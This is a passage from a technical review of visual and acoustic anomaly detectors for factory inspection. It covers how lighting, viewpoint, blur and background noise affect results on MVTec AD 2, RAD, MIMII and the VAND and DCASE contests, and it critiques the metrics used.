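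INP-Former builds a few "prototypes" of normal appearance from each test image and uses them to reconstruct the image's features. *Reproducing INP-Former* (Liang and Osorio Rivera, 2026) reports that, with the standard six prototypes, the method's AU-PRO at the 5% limit fell from 34.5% under regular light to 28.5% under mixed light, even though a change of light affects the prototypes too. With a single prototype, it fell less, from 37.1% to 34.0%. This is possibly because one of the six prototypes may come to represent the defect itself, but Liang and Osorio Rivera did not establish the cause and trained each version only once.

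The lighting change explains only part of why MVTec AD 2 is difficult. INP-Former's image-level AUROC was 99.7% on the older MVTec AD and 63.4% on the new public set. That set includes every lighting condition, but the AU-PRO of 34.5% shows that the detector also performed poorly under the lighting it was trained on. Low contrast, tiny defects and wide variation among good products are likely causes.

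### Changes of viewpoint, blur and background

The conditions in MVTec AD 2 differ only in lighting, but an earlier dataset, RAD, also varies the viewpoint. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2024) built it by photographing a metal work platform full of holes, with and without stray bolts, cable ties, sponges and tape. They moved the camera freely, lit the platform unevenly, and blurred some images by changing the camera's distance or steadiness. Many images combine two or three of these disturbances. The detectors learned from 213 images of the empty platform and were tested on another 73, plus 1,224 images with objects.

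Most of the 11 detectors could detect an object on the platform. RD++ reached an AUROC of 98.3% for whole images, RD4AD 97.6% and PatchCore 97.5%. Locating the object was harder, and the same three detectors had AU-PRO scores of 86.1%, 90.3% and 79.8% respectively. WinCLIP, which compares images with text descriptions and needs no training images, had the highest AUROC, 98.6%, but an AU-PRO of only 51.8%. These results probably overstate how well the detectors would find subtler defects, since a bolt on a metal plate is easier to notice than a faint scratch.

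Cheng and colleagues give no separate scores for clear images, so RAD cannot show which detector's performance fell most. They conclude that memory-bank detectors handle changes of viewpoint and lighting best, but they base this mainly on example images, and PatchCore, a memory-bank detector, scores ten points lower than RD4AD on AU-PRO.

The examples are more useful for identifying the errors. Detectors often marked bright spots as anomalies, which would cause false alarms. Blur lowered the anomaly scores of images with objects, which makes missed detections more likely. When the viewpoint changed, the holes appeared in new places, and almost every detector marked some of them as anomalies.

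*Robust AD* (2025) presents RobustAD, a collection of defect images in which lighting, object pose, background clutter and other conditions change in a controlled way. This design can separate the effects that RAD mixes together. RobustAD's measure, the Average Relative Drop, compares a detector's performance under changed conditions with its performance under the training conditions, much like the last column of the table above.

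A relative drop is easy to understand, but it should be reported with the original score, as PatchCore's result shows. It can also understate a loss of AUROC. If AUROC falls from 90% to 70%, the relative drop is 22%, but the detector has lost half of its advantage over random guessing, which scores 50%.

### The VAND contests of 2025 and 2026

Visual Anomaly and Novelty Detection (VAND) is a yearly contest held with a computer-vision conference. In 2024, one of its tracks tested detectors on artificially altered images. In 2025, the organisers replaced these images with the MVTec AD 2 dataset.

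Teams could train only on normal images and had about six weeks to prepare their systems. Each account could submit results to the server twice a week, but a team could open several accounts, which weakened this limit. The organisers ranked systems by segmentation F1 on the regular and mixed sets separately, then averaged the two ranks. They accepted only systems with public code and a technical report whose results they could reproduce. Five systems met these conditions, and four of them used INP-Former.

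| Rank | System | Main approach | F1, regular light (%) | F1, mixed light (%) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ISVL | INP-Former on image tiles, with clean-up of the defect map | 53.8 | 51.4 | 4% |
| 2 | RoBiS | INP-Former with varied training images and learned thresholding | 51.0 | 46.5 | 9% |
| 3 | ASEG | GLASS combined with INP-Former | 50.4 | 44.5 | 12% |
| 4 | SuperAD | Memory bank of features from a large pretrained network | 47.8 | 43.2 | 10% |
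| 5 | Filter-Former | INP-Former with varied training images | 44.4 | 39.7 | 11% |

All five scored more than twice as high as the best established detector. Resolution may explain some of the improvement. Liang and Osorio Rivera shrank each whole test image to 392 pixels, which can erase a small defect. The contest systems used inputs of at least 448 × 448 pixels and often cut the image into tiles to preserve detail.

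Heckler-Kram and colleagues attribute the progress mainly to large pretrained networks and to training images altered to imitate different conditions, but they still consider the task far from solved. They also doubt that every system would be practical in a factory, since no team reported how long its system took to run or how much memory it used. Some teams also chose different types of model for different products.

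The 2026 rules addressed both concerns. The *Visual Anomaly and Novelty Detection 2026 Challenge* offered about $6,000 for the best balance of efficiency and performance, twice the prize for performance alone. Teams in the industrial track had to use the same architecture and settings for all eight products.

*SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that scored 57.4% under regular light and 54.4% under mixed light, 3.6 and 2.9 points above ISVL, the 2025 winner. Its score fell by 5.3% in relative terms, slightly more than ISVL's 4.4%, so its advantage comes from better detection overall, not greater resistance to lighting changes.

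### How SuperADD finds a defect

SuperADD extends SuperAD and, like PatchCore, compares each part of an image with a memory bank of normal features. The features come from DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network with about 840 million parameters. The network is "frozen" (its parameters stay fixed), so engineers only have to fill a new memory bank and calculate a threshold to prepare the system for a new product.

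**Overlapping tiles.** The software shrinks each image to 62.5% of its width and height and cuts it into tiles of 640 × 640 pixels. For a side of *L* pixels, the number of tiles is

*n* = ⌈(*L* − 640) ÷ 384⌉ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding up. A side of 1,600 pixels needs four tiles, starting at pixels 0, 320, 640 and 960. Objects cut off at a tile's edge can look anomalous, so the software discards surplus results near the edges and keeps those from the neighbouring tile. Tiles also stop the network from relating distant parts of the image, which reduced false detections in the empty areas between loose objects such as wall plugs. Roming and colleagues report that tiles helped with most products but not with fabric or vials.

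The software imitates different exposure times by multiplying the pixel values of training images by a random factor from 0.8 to 1.2. Roming and colleagues describe this step as happening after normalization, which subtracts a standard average brightness of roughly 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the software follows that order, the step changes contrast more than exposure. A factor of 1.2 would darken a pixel from 0.20 to 0.15, while a 20% brighter lamp would raise it to 0.24.

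The network produces a list of features for each block of 16 × 16 pixels at four of its 32 layers. Keeping every list would make searches slow, so the software stores only the unusual ones in a memory bank. For each list, it finds the 100 nearest neighbours and counts how many are closer than the average neighbour distance. A block of plain background might have 100 such neighbours, and a rare but harmless reflection only five. The software fills the bank starting with the lists that have the lowest counts. Keeping rare normal features should prevent some false alarms, but it would also make the software more likely to keep features of an unnoticed defect in the training images.

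**Scoring and threshold.** For a new image, the software calculates nearest-neighbour distances as PatchCore does, but separately for each of the four layers, and averages the results. To set the threshold, it leaves an eighth of the training images out of the bank, takes the 95th percentile of their distances, and multiplies it by a factor between 1.3 and 1.5 that worked well in the team's experiments. All these images were taken under the regular lighting, so the threshold does not adapt to new lighting.

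**Clean-up of the defect map.** Thresholding can break a long scratch into pieces. The software joins the pieces along lines in 16 directions. It can bridge gaps of about 50 pixels in a map at a quarter of the original resolution. It keeps the joined areas only where the anomaly score is at least 80% of the threshold. Finally, it fills any closed outline, which helps when a detector marks only the edge of a large defect, such as a scrap of cloth on fabric.

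Roming and colleagues don't report scores with individual steps removed, so how much each step contributes is unclear. The closest substitute is a comparison with SuperAD, which used an older network with about 300 million parameters and filled its bank from only 16 images per product. The table gives F1 in percent.

| Product | SuperAD, regular | SuperAD, mixed | SuperADD, regular | SuperADD, mixed |
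|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 17.3 | 1.9 | 11.6 | 0.4 |
| Fabric | 77.4 | 65.3 | 88.5 | 86.1 |
| Fruit jelly | 41.3 | 40.9 | 68.0 | 67.8 |
| Rice | 60.9 | 61.2 | 73.8 | 74.3 |
| Sheet metal | 59.5 | 59.7 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| Vial | 42.8 | 40.8 | 64.4 | 63.5 |
| Wall plugs | 13.7 | 6.7 | 26.4 | 18.4 |
| Walnuts | 69.1 | 69.1 | 70.9 | 68.8 |

SuperADD's average gain over SuperAD was 9.7 points under regular light and 11.2 under mixed light. On fabric, the loss from the lighting change shrank from 12.1 points to 2.3. The brightness changes may have helped, but so may the newer network or the larger choice of training images. SuperADD achieved these gains under stricter rules than SuperAD, whose thresholds Zhang and colleagues had chosen using the marked defects in the public set.

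Both systems failed almost completely on cans under mixed light. Roming and colleagues report that SuperADD often misses very thin scratches on cans and sheet metal. After the shrinking step, each block covers about 26 × 26 pixels of the original image, so a scratch two pixels wide fills only about 8% of a block. However, SuperADD did locate very small defects in rice and walnuts.

Scores on the public set did not reliably predict the hidden results. SuperADD scored 79.2% on wall plugs in the public set but only 26.4% in the regular set, where Roming and colleagues say the defects are subtler. SuperAD's score on fabric rose instead, from 28.2% to 77.4%.

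### What the scores reveal about missed parts

Segmentation F1 does not measure how many defective parts pass inspection, which is what a factory needs to know. Precision and recall in the contest are calculated over all the pixels in a product's test set together, so large defects dominate the score. Suppose one part has a defect of 10,000 pixels and 99 others have defects of 10 pixels each. A detector that perfectly marks the large defect and nothing else has an F1 score of 95% but misses 99 of the 100 defective parts. Another detector that finds all 100 defects but marks three times the correct area has an F1 score of only 50%. Zhang and colleagues write that the measure gives equal emphasis to defects of every size, which is incorrect when the pixels are combined in this way.

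In SuperADD's clean-up step, joining and filling can add marked pixels only to an image that already has some. If a factory rejected every part whose image had a marked pixel, these operations could raise pixel-level F1 without changing which parts were rejected.

Scores for whole images are closer to what a factory needs, but they can also mislead. SuperAD's image-level F1 rose from 70.2% under regular light to 74.4% under mixed light, while its segmentation score fell. The new lighting may have raised the anomaly scores, causing the system to flag more images, both defective and normal. Flagging every image can produce a high F1 score when most test images are defective. In RAD's cable-tie test, 80% of the images contain the defect, a cable tie, so flagging every image would give an F1 of 89%. One detector, SAA, achieved this score with an AUROC of 20%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

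Some of the missed defects are serious. SuperADD has trouble detecting missing parts, such as a broken wall plug or an empty vial. Zhang and colleagues found that SuperAD also failed to detect missing parts and blurred objects, and that air bubbles and bright reflections caused false detections.

The collections also omit many disturbances. Heckler-Kram and colleagues note that a factory camera's angle or focus may change and that ageing lamps can make the light uneven. Of these, MVTec AD 2 tests only changes in lighting. RAD includes blur from an unsteady camera, but neither collection includes controlled tests of dust, a dirty lens or an ageing sensor. *ISP-AD* warns that most public data sets favour optimal imaging conditions, which makes detectors look more suitable for factories than they are.

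However, the mixed set may be harder than a factory in one respect, because a contest system has to handle every condition with one preset threshold. In a factory, a faded lamp usually stays faded until someone replaces it, so engineers can recalibrate.

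## How background sound hides or imitates machine faults

A speck of dust affects only part of an image, but a microphone adds together all the sounds that reach it. A recording of a pump also contains sound from the compressor beside it, nearby speech and echoes from the walls. Whether this background causes an error depends on how its energy and the energy of the fault's sound are spread over frequency and time.

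### From sound sources to a spectrogram

A simple equation describes the recording *y*(*t*):

*y*(*t*) = (*h*₀ ∗ *s*)(*t*) + Σᵢ (*h*ᵢ ∗ *n*ᵢ)(*t*) + *e*(*t*)

Here *s* is the sound of the inspected machine, each *n*ᵢ is the sound of another source, and *e* is electrical noise from the microphone and its circuits. Each *h* is a room impulse response, which is what the microphone would record if the source made one very short click. It begins with the direct sound, followed by weaker copies reflected from the floor, walls and other machines. The symbol ∗ means convolution, which treats every instant of the source's sound as a click and adds up all the delayed copies.

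To build part of their contest data, covering five machine types, Nishida and colleagues measured impulse responses in a laboratory, from the machine and from each loudspeaker to two microphones. They then convolved these responses with existing recordings of machines and environmental noise, so that both sounds seem to come from the same room.

The powers of unrelated sounds add on average in each band of the log-mel spectrogram, although their waves may partly reinforce or cancel in a single frame. Taking the logarithm makes the values in quiet bands very sensitive to added sound.

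Suppose a healthy machine produces 40 dB in one band and a fault raises this to 46 dB. With background sound of 50 dB in that band, the measured level is 50.4 dB for the healthy machine and 51.5 dB for the faulty one. The background reduces the difference from 6 dB to about 1 dB. It also raises the healthy machine's measured level by 10.4 dB, more than the 6 dB added by the fault, so a detector trained only on quiet recordings could raise a false alarm. In a band where the machine produces 60 dB, the same background would add only 0.4 dB.

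### How much a fault raises its band

If *P*_f is the fault's power in a band and *P*_r is the power of everything else there, the fault raises the band's level by

Δ*L* = 10 log₁₀((*P*_f + *P*_r) ÷ *P*_r) = 10 log₁₀(1 + 10^(SNR/10))

The SNR in this formula compares the fault with everything else in the band, including the machine's normal sound.

| SNR of the fault in its band | Rise in the band's level |
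|---|---|
| 10 dB | 10.4 dB |
| 0 dB | 3.0 dB |
| −6 dB | 0.97 dB |
| −10 dB | 0.41 dB |
| −20 dB | 0.04 dB |

Some faults remove a sound instead of adding one, such as when a blocked fan moves less air. The same formula gives the resulting drop in sound level.

Random variation in the background limits how small a rise a detector can find. In steady hiss, the level of a single narrow frequency line varies between frames with a standard deviation of about 5.6 dB. Averaging the power over *n* independent frames reduces this to about 4.3 ÷ √*n* dB, or 0.35 dB for a ten-second clip, which holds about 156 separate frames of 64 milliseconds. A fault as strong as the background at that frequency (0 dB) raises the level by about 3 dB, almost nine times the random variation. At −10 dB, the fault raises it by only about 0.4 dB, or 1.2 times the variation.

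For a fault at −20 dB, the software would have to average about 11 minutes of sound just to make the random variation as small as the rise in sound level the fault causes. Few factories are likely to have background noise that stays constant to within 0.04 dB for that long.

Mel bands are wide at high frequencies, which makes a high-pitched whine harder to find. If a band is ten frequency lines wide and the background is even, the band contains ten times as much background as the line with the whine. A whine that equals the background in its own line (0 dB) is then at −10 dB in the band, and raises the band's level by 0.41 dB instead of 3.0 dB. The level of the wider band also varies less, which offsets part of this loss, but the whine still stands out by only about four times the random variation instead of nine.

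### Why one overall SNR figure misleads

Experimenters usually calculate a single SNR from the total power at all frequencies, but this figure can be the same for a fault that is almost impossible to find and one that is obvious. Suppose a fault has 1% of the power of everything else in the recording, an overall SNR of −20 dB. If the fault is a whine at 200 Hz, in a band with 20% of the other power, its SNR in that band is −13 dB and it raises the band's level by 0.2 dB. If the whine is at 4,000 Hz, in a quiet band with 0.1% of the other power, its SNR is +10 dB and it raises the band's level by 10.4 dB.

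Averaging over time causes a similar problem. If a click lasts 0.1 seconds in a ten-second clip, its power during that moment is 100 times its average over the clip. With a steady background, an SNR of −20 dB for the clip corresponds to 0 dB during the click.

Published SNRs also tend to compare the machine's total sound, rather than the fault's sound alone, with the background. Suppose the fault is 20 dB weaker than the machine's normal sound in the same band, and the background is as loud as the machine. The fault is then 23 dB below the machine and background combined. Removing all the background would still leave it 20 dB below the machine's normal sound, which masks it.

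### Which sounds hide faults and which imitate them

The effect of a background sound also depends on the type of fault. A tonal fault, such as a whining gear, adds sound at a steady frequency. A rattling fault, such as a loose plate, produces rapid knocks that spread over many frequencies. An intermittent fault may produce only an occasional click.

**Steady hum** from fans or transformers occupies a few narrow frequency bands. It can hide a tonal fault in those bands but barely affects a rattle, which also appears at other frequencies. If the training recordings contain the hum, a detector can learn it as normal. False alarms become more likely when the hum starts, stops or changes pitch, since a tone in a new band looks like a new whine.

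**Neighbouring machines** are harder to deal with because they can make the same kinds of sound as the inspected machine. They can hide tonal and rattling faults, and a loose plate on a neighbouring machine may sound just like one on the inspected machine. *Anomalous Sound Detection Using Separation Features and Paired-Mixture Representation Learning* (2026) describes two versions of a detector that learns from pairs of mixtures, in which the same normal recording is combined with different sounds from other machines. Both versions outperformed a comparison detector in tests with other machines' sounds at each of seven signal-to-noise ratios. The trained systems and their normal reference recordings stayed the same at every ratio, so differences in the results between ratios come from the added sound.

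**Short impacts**, such as a dropped tool, contain many frequencies but last only a fraction of a second, so they hide little beyond that moment. They mainly cause false alarms, because one impact resembles an intermittent fault and repeated hammering resembles a rattle.

**Speech** comes in bursts, with tones that glide up and down, and much of its energy lies between about 100 and 4,000 Hz. Averaging over a long recording can separate speech from a machine whine that stays at one frequency. In a short clip, speech may cause a false alarm or hide a click during a loud word.

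**Echo** blurs the gaps between knocks. In a room where sound takes one second to fade by 60 dB, it fades by only 6 dB between knocks a tenth of a second apart, so a rattle begins to resemble steady noise. Reflections can also weaken or strengthen a tone. A reflection that travels 34 cm farther than the direct sound arrives about a millisecond later and partly cancels it at 500 Hz. If the reflection has half the amplitude of the direct sound, it lowers a 500 Hz whine by 6 dB and raises a 1,000 Hz whine by 3.5 dB. Parking a trolley near the microphone can change these reflections, which changes the recorded spectrum of a healthy machine without adding any noise.

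The machine's direct sound weakens by about 6 dB each time the **distance** to the microphone doubles, while background sound arriving from all around the room stays at roughly the same level. Moving a microphone from 0.5 to 2 metres away lowers the direct sound by about 12 dB. If background dominates the frequency band, a fault that raises the measured level by 3.0 dB at 0.5 metres raises it by only 0.27 dB at 2 metres.

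*Quantum Kernel Anomaly Detection Using AR-Derived Features from Non-Contact Acoustic Monitoring* (2025) reports sound levels in a room with several machines. The level was 43.6 to 43.8 dB at 0 metres from one machine and 39.7 to 40.3 dB at 2 and 3 metres. Direct sound alone should fall by 3.5 dB between 2 and 3 metres, so the microphone was probably recording mostly background and echoes at those distances. If the 40 dB measured there was all background, the machine's own sound was only about 1 dB louder than the background even at 0 metres.

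| Background | Faults it hides most easily | When it causes false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Steady hum | Tonal faults in the same bands | When it starts, stops or changes pitch |
| Neighbouring machines | Tonal and rattling faults | When another machine whines or rattles |
| Short impacts | Clicks at the same moment | When they resemble knocks from the machine |
| Speech | Clicks during loud words | When its tones are new to the detector |
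| Echo | Rattles, and tones that it cancels | When objects or the microphone move |
| Greater distance | Quiet faults of any type | When other sources dominate the recording |

These entries are derived from acoustic principles. Factory experiments seldom test them separately, and recorded factory noise usually contains several of these sounds together.

### How an autoencoder scores a noisy clip

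Purohit, Tanabe and colleagues (2019), in *MIMII Dataset*, tested a small autoencoder that later studies often use for comparison. Like the DCASE baseline, it takes five consecutive spectrogram frames at a time and scores a clip by its average squared reconstruction error. It uses only 64 frequency bands, so each group of five frames has 320 numbers, which the network compresses to eight. Each frame lasts 64 milliseconds, and a new one starts every 32 milliseconds. A ten-second clip yields 313 frames and 309 overlapping groups of five, according to Holla (2026) in *Transformer Based Machine Fault Detection From Audio Input*.

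Because the error is squared, a brief, loud disturbance strongly affects the score. Suppose a dropped tool raises all 64 bands by 20 dB for three frames, and the network reproduces none of the change. The impact adds about 400 × 3/313 = 3.8 to the average squared error. A fault that produces a steady whine, raising one band by 3 dB, adds only 9/64 = 0.14, so the harmless impact affects the score about 27 times as much.

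Steady hiss also leaves an error, even if the training clips contain it, because eight numbers cannot describe random variation in 320 values. On a logarithmic scale, this variation is about the same size however loud the hiss is. Louder hiss therefore adds little random error in the bands that hiss already dominates, but it also dominates more of the quiet bands.

Each group of frames covers only about 0.19 seconds, which makes some intermittent faults hard to detect even without noise. If a valve skips a stroke, the recording contains a longer silence than usual. Short silences between strokes are normal, so the network may reconstruct each part of the longer one accurately and miss the fault.

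### The same machines at three noise levels

MIMII contains sounds from valves, pumps, fans and slide rails, with seven machines of each type. Purohit and colleagues recorded 26,092 normal clips and 6,065 clips with faults such as leaks, contamination, unbalanced fans and damaged rails. They placed the microphones 50 cm from the machine, or 10 cm for valves.

The researchers recorded background noise separately in several factories and added it to the machine sounds. For each machine, they calculated the average power of its clips, then scaled random pieces of factory noise to give the chosen signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). The noise has a quarter of the machine's power at 6 dB and four times its power at −6 dB. The table shows the autoencoder's average AUROC and the share of its advantage over random guessing that it lost when the SNR fell from 6 to −6 dB.

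| Machine type | 6 dB | 0 dB | −6 dB | Share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve | 67% | 61% | 53% | 82% |
| Pump | 81% | 74% | 68% | 42% |
| Fan | 94% | 84% | 70% | 55% |
| Slide rail | 90% | 80% | 70% | 50% |

Fault detection got worse for every machine type as the noise increased, but valve faults were already difficult to detect at 6 dB. Purohit and colleagues explain that valve sounds are short and sparse, so the error averaged over a ten-second clip tends to be small. If a fault changes the sound in only 2% of the frames, averaging cuts its contribution to a fiftieth. Fans run continuously, so a fault can affect the whole clip.

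The averages hide large differences between machines of the same type. As the SNR dropped from 6 to −6 dB, one pump fell only from 99% to 93%, while one fan fell from 100% to 70%. Another pump rose from 45% to 52%, but both results are close to guessing, so the rise does not mean that noise helped. Differences in the frequencies of the fault and the noise could explain much of this variation, but a single SNR for all frequencies cannot confirm it.

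Results for different machine types are also hard to compare, because the researchers scaled the noise to each machine's loudness. At −6 dB, a quiet machine was tested against quieter background noise than a loud one. If the valves were quieter than the fans, fault detection for valves would be even worse with both machines in the same factory.

Purohit and colleagues seem to have trained a separate network for each noise level. If so, each network was trained on the same type and level of noise it was tested on, and the drop in performance comes mainly from masking. A detector trained in quiet conditions could also make errors because the noise is unfamiliar.

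The 2019 results show how noise affects one simple detector, not what current detectors can achieve. Later studies do not always use all three noise levels. Holla, for example, compared newer networks on only the 6 dB recordings, so the comparison does not measure how noise affects them.

### How nearest-neighbour detectors react

Many newer detectors work much like PatchCore, but with a network already trained on a large collection of general sounds. The score is the cosine distance between a clip's features *f* and those of the closest stored normal clip *f*ᵢ:

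*A* = minᵢ ½(1 − cos(*f*, *f*ᵢ))

Background sound changes the features too, so a healthy clip may have no close match among clips recorded under other conditions.

Saengthong and Shinozaki (2026), in *Sub-Band Spectral Matching with Localized Score Aggregation for Robust Anomalous Sound Detection*, identify two weaknesses in comparing whole clips. First, frequency bands with large feature values dominate the cosine similarity. For example, if two bands have feature vectors of magnitude 10 and 2 in both the test clip and the stored clip, their similarities are weighted 96% and 4%. A fault that lowers the weaker band's similarity from 1 to 0.5 then raises the anomaly score by only 0.010, while a harmless change that lowers the stronger band's similarity from 1 to 0.97 raises it by 0.014.

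The other weakness is that a single stored clip has to match the test clip in every frequency band. One normal clip may match the low frequencies and another the high frequencies, but the detector can use only one of them. The mismatch in the other frequencies raises the anomaly score even when the machine is healthy.

Saengthong and Shinozaki's method divides the features into frequency bands, finds the closest normal example for each band separately and averages the distances with equal weight. In the example above, the fault would then add 0.125 to the score and the harmless change 0.0075. The method is meant to make normal scores vary less without losing too much of the gap between normal and faulty ones. In the bell-curve model, this would be the reverse of case A, in which noise widened the spread of scores.

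The table gives results on development recordings from five DCASE contests, averaged over six types of features. Each score is a percentage that combines AUROC and pAUC. "Normalization" means adjusting each distance for how closely the normal examples lie together.

| Method | Without normalization | With normalization |
|---|---|---|
| One match for the whole clip | 60.5 | 61.4 |
| Separate match for each band | 61.3 | 64.6 |

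Matching each band separately added only 0.8 points on its own. It helped much more when combined with normalization, perhaps because distances in different bands are hard to compare otherwise. When the researchers chose the band width using only other years' contests, the average gain over whole-clip matching on the contests' evaluation recordings was 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.3).

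Saengthong and Shinozaki conclude from further comparisons that most of the gain comes from letting different bands use different stored clips, so loud bands are probably not the main reason for it. Equal weighting helped more with some features than with others.

In tests with BEATs, a pretrained audio network, using the highest band score instead of the average lowered performance on all six sets of recordings, by 0.1 to 4.4 points. The highest score might seem better for detecting a whine confined to one band, but it also lets noise in any single band determine the overall score, which may explain the losses.

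Matching each frequency band separately could also miss some faults. If a pump produces the low frequencies of slow running and the high frequencies of fast running at the same time, each band may closely match normal sound even though the combination is abnormal. Saengthong and Shinozaki acknowledge that very narrow bands can discard information about faults.

The contest recordings vary in load, speed and other conditions as well as noise, so results on them cannot by themselves confirm the researchers' description of their method as robust to noise. The researchers also used MIMII at 6, 0 and −6 dB, but only to compare types of features using whole-clip matching, so that test cannot show how much separate matching helps as noise increases.

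Saengthong and Shinozaki found that keeping each feature's highest value over time consistently worked better than keeping its average, and they attribute this to the highest value preserving brief events. It would also preserve the sound of a dropped tool, so the advantage might shrink in a workshop with frequent impacts.

In the same test, an LPC spectrum, which is a smooth curve fitted to the peaks of the spectrum, outperformed the BEATs features. A larger network is therefore not always better for machine sounds, but these results come from only four types of machine. Saengthong and Shinozaki also suggest that the LPC spectrum may be more sensitive to background noise when a machine makes a steady sound and the SNR is low.

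### Removing noise from engine recordings

Engineers can also try to remove background noise before the detector scores a clip. Mohseni and Aliyari Shoorehdeli tested this on a car-engine production line in *Improving Engine Sound Analysis in Hot-Test Environments* (2026). In a hot test, workers run a newly assembled engine and check it for leaks, electrical problems and unusual sounds. The test lasts seven and a half minutes and includes steady running at 1,300, 1,750 and 2,200 revolutions per minute.

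The researchers put a smartphone on a tripod 30 to 40 cm above the engine, a distance they chose by trial and error. They recorded engines with and without environmental noise, then added random noise to the clean recordings to make training examples. Their network, RAB-U-Net, compresses a noisy spectrogram and rebuilds it without the noise. It extends a common design called U-Net with connections that preserve detail and components that give more weight to useful areas of the spectrogram. The version that predicts the clean engine sound had slightly lower errors than the version that predicts the noise.

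The table compares the network with six other methods. The SNR counts every difference from the clean recording as noise, and the third column gives that noise's power as a share of the engine sound's power. The spectral error is the typical difference from the clean spectrogram.

| Method | SNR after processing | Remaining error as share of engine power | Spectral error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAB-U-Net | 14.7 dB | 3.4% | 2.8 dB |
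| U-Net | 12.5 dB | 5.6% | 3.4 dB |
| Res-Net | 10.9 dB | 8.1% | 4.1 dB |
| X-Net | 9.3 dB | 12% | 5.0 dB |
| Wavelet denoising | 8.2 dB | 15% | 5.9 dB |
| Wiener filter | 7.8 dB | 17% | 6.2 dB |
| Band-pass filter | 7.5 dB | 18% | 6.5 dB |

RAB-U-Net did best on every measure, but the results don't show how much noise it removed because Mohseni and Aliyari Shoorehdeli don't give the SNR before processing. They also don't state how many recordings they used. The band-pass filter is a weak comparison because it keeps only a range around the engine's lowest harmonics, so it also removes much of the engine's sound.

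Mohseni and Aliyari Shoorehdeli did not test whether the cleaned recordings make faults easier to detect. The remaining error could hide a quiet fault. A fault 20 dB weaker than the engine has 1% of its power, less than a third of the error that RAB-U-Net leaves. The typical spectral error of 2.8 dB is almost as large as the 3.0 dB rise caused by a fault as strong as the other sound in its frequency band. Averaging over time would reduce the random part of this error, but not any consistent distortion by the network.

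As further evidence, the researchers compared the strongest frequencies before and after processing. At 1,300 revolutions per minute, the lowest peak in each of four noisy recordings was at 47 or 78 Hz. After processing, it was at 31 Hz in all four, as in the clean recording. However, the analysis is coarse, because almost all the listed frequencies fall on steps of about 15.6 Hz. The engine's rotation frequency changes by only 7.5 Hz between 1,300 and 1,750 revolutions per minute, which is less than one step.

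The close match could even mean that the network removes fault sounds as noise, just as an image denoiser can erase a faint scratch. This may happen if the network was trained only on healthy engines, because it may then make every recording resemble a healthy engine. To test for this, engineers would have to add known fault sounds to noisy recordings and compare how many faults a detector finds before and after the network processes them.

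## How acoustic detectors perform in factory noise

The network that cleaned the engine recordings was trained on recordings without background noise, which many factories cannot make because their machines never all stop at once. Since 2020, a yearly contest has compared other ways of finding faults in noisy recordings. In 2026, the organisers added a second microphone to help teams, but 106 of the 173 systems entered scored below a simple autoencoder that used only one microphone.

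### The contest from 2020 to 2025

DCASE Task 2 began in 2020 with the rule that detectors may learn only from normal sounds. In 2021, the organisers added domain shift, a change in conditions between training and testing. Since 2022, detectors have had to use one threshold for both the original and changed conditions, with no label showing which condition a test clip comes from. Until 2023, teams could practise on the machine types used in the final test. Since then, the final test has used new types, to simulate the situation of a customer who has one unfamiliar machine and no recordings of its faults.

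In the 2025 edition, teams also received 100 extra clips for each machine, containing either the machine without background noise or the noise without the machine (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2025, *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2025 Challenge Task 2*). A factory could record the machine alone when the rest of the building is idle, and the background noise when the machine is off.

*Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration for First-Shot Anomalous Sound Detection* (Mkrtchian, 2026) cites two of the organisers' findings from that year. Among the top 20 teams, those with a higher AUROC in the original condition tended to have a lower one in the changed condition, and only four teams beat the official baselines in both. Good results on the practice machines also did not predict good results in the final test.

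### Two microphones in 2026

For 2026, the organisers replaced the extra clips with a second channel. One microphone stands near the machine and the other farther away, where it should pick up less machine sound relative to the background. Comparing the two channels may show which sounds come from outside the machine. Nishida and colleagues intend this set-up for sites that cannot silence the machine or its surroundings but can install another microphone.

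The organisers recorded noise in factories and suburban areas, replayed it through loudspeakers in a laboratory, and recorded it again with the microphones they used for the machines. Each machine type has 990 normal training clips from the original condition, ten from the changed one, and 200 test clips, half of them from faulty machines. Teams practised on seven "development" types, for which they had the correct answers. The organisers simulated five of these from measured echoes, as described earlier. They directly recorded the other two, the fan and one of two toy cars, and all five types in the final test.

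The official score is the harmonic mean, across all machines, of three numbers per machine: the AUROC for each of the two conditions and the pAUC for both conditions together, at false alarm rates up to 10%. Each AUROC compares the healthy clips from one condition with the faulty clips from both. One bad result lowers a harmonic mean more than it would lower an ordinary average. On the directly recorded toy car, for example, the autoencoder baseline had an AUROC of 75.6% in the original condition and 37.9% in the changed one, with a pAUC of 54.0%. The harmonic mean of these numbers is 51.6%, while their ordinary average is 55.8%.

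### Results by machine type

Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories (MERL) won with 70.2%, against 59.8% for the autoencoder baseline. The next team scored 65.5%. The table shows DCASE's published results for these two systems and two others that use the far microphone in simpler ways. Each cell gives AUROC, then pAUC, in percent. Random guessing scores about 50% on both.

| Machine | Autoencoder baseline | MERL | KATECH | Residual View |
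|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy drone | 56.5 / 55.1 | 71.8 / 63.5 | 60.9 / 59.6 | 58.1 / 63.5 |
| Toothbrush | 61.6 / 59.8 | 68.4 / 61.7 | 53.4 / 56.7 | 55.8 / 54.6 |
| Sewing machine | 63.1 / 58.1 | 71.5 / 68.8 | 61.4 / 54.4 | 64.4 / 63.4 |
| Sander | 53.2 / 50.9 | 69.5 / 57.4 | 57.8 / 50.6 | 53.3 / 51.7 |
| Dust collector | 77.8 / 61.8 | 88.6 / 75.7 | 82.3 / 67.3 | 79.4 / 73.0 |
| **Official score** | 59.8 | 70.2 | 60.2 | 60.7 |

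MERL's system beat the baseline on every machine, with the largest AUROC gains on the sander (16.3 points) and the toy drone (15.3 points). The other two systems scored less than a point above the baseline. With 100 healthy and 100 faulty clips per machine, an AUROC near 60% has a standard error of about four points, so differences that small could be due to chance.

Even the winner, MERL's system, would be hard to use in a factory because it misses many faults when false alarms are kept low. Without the contest's rescaling, its pAUC of 57.4% on the sander means it caught about 19% of faulty clips on average at false alarm rates up to 10%, compared with 5% for random guessing. On the dust collector, the machine on which it did best, it caught about 54%.

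In their June 2026 paper, the organisers, Nishida and colleagues, promised an analysis of the entries for the DCASE workshop, but they do not appear to have published one by early October. For now, the teams' own reports are the main evidence about why the systems differ.

### Subtracting the far microphone's sound

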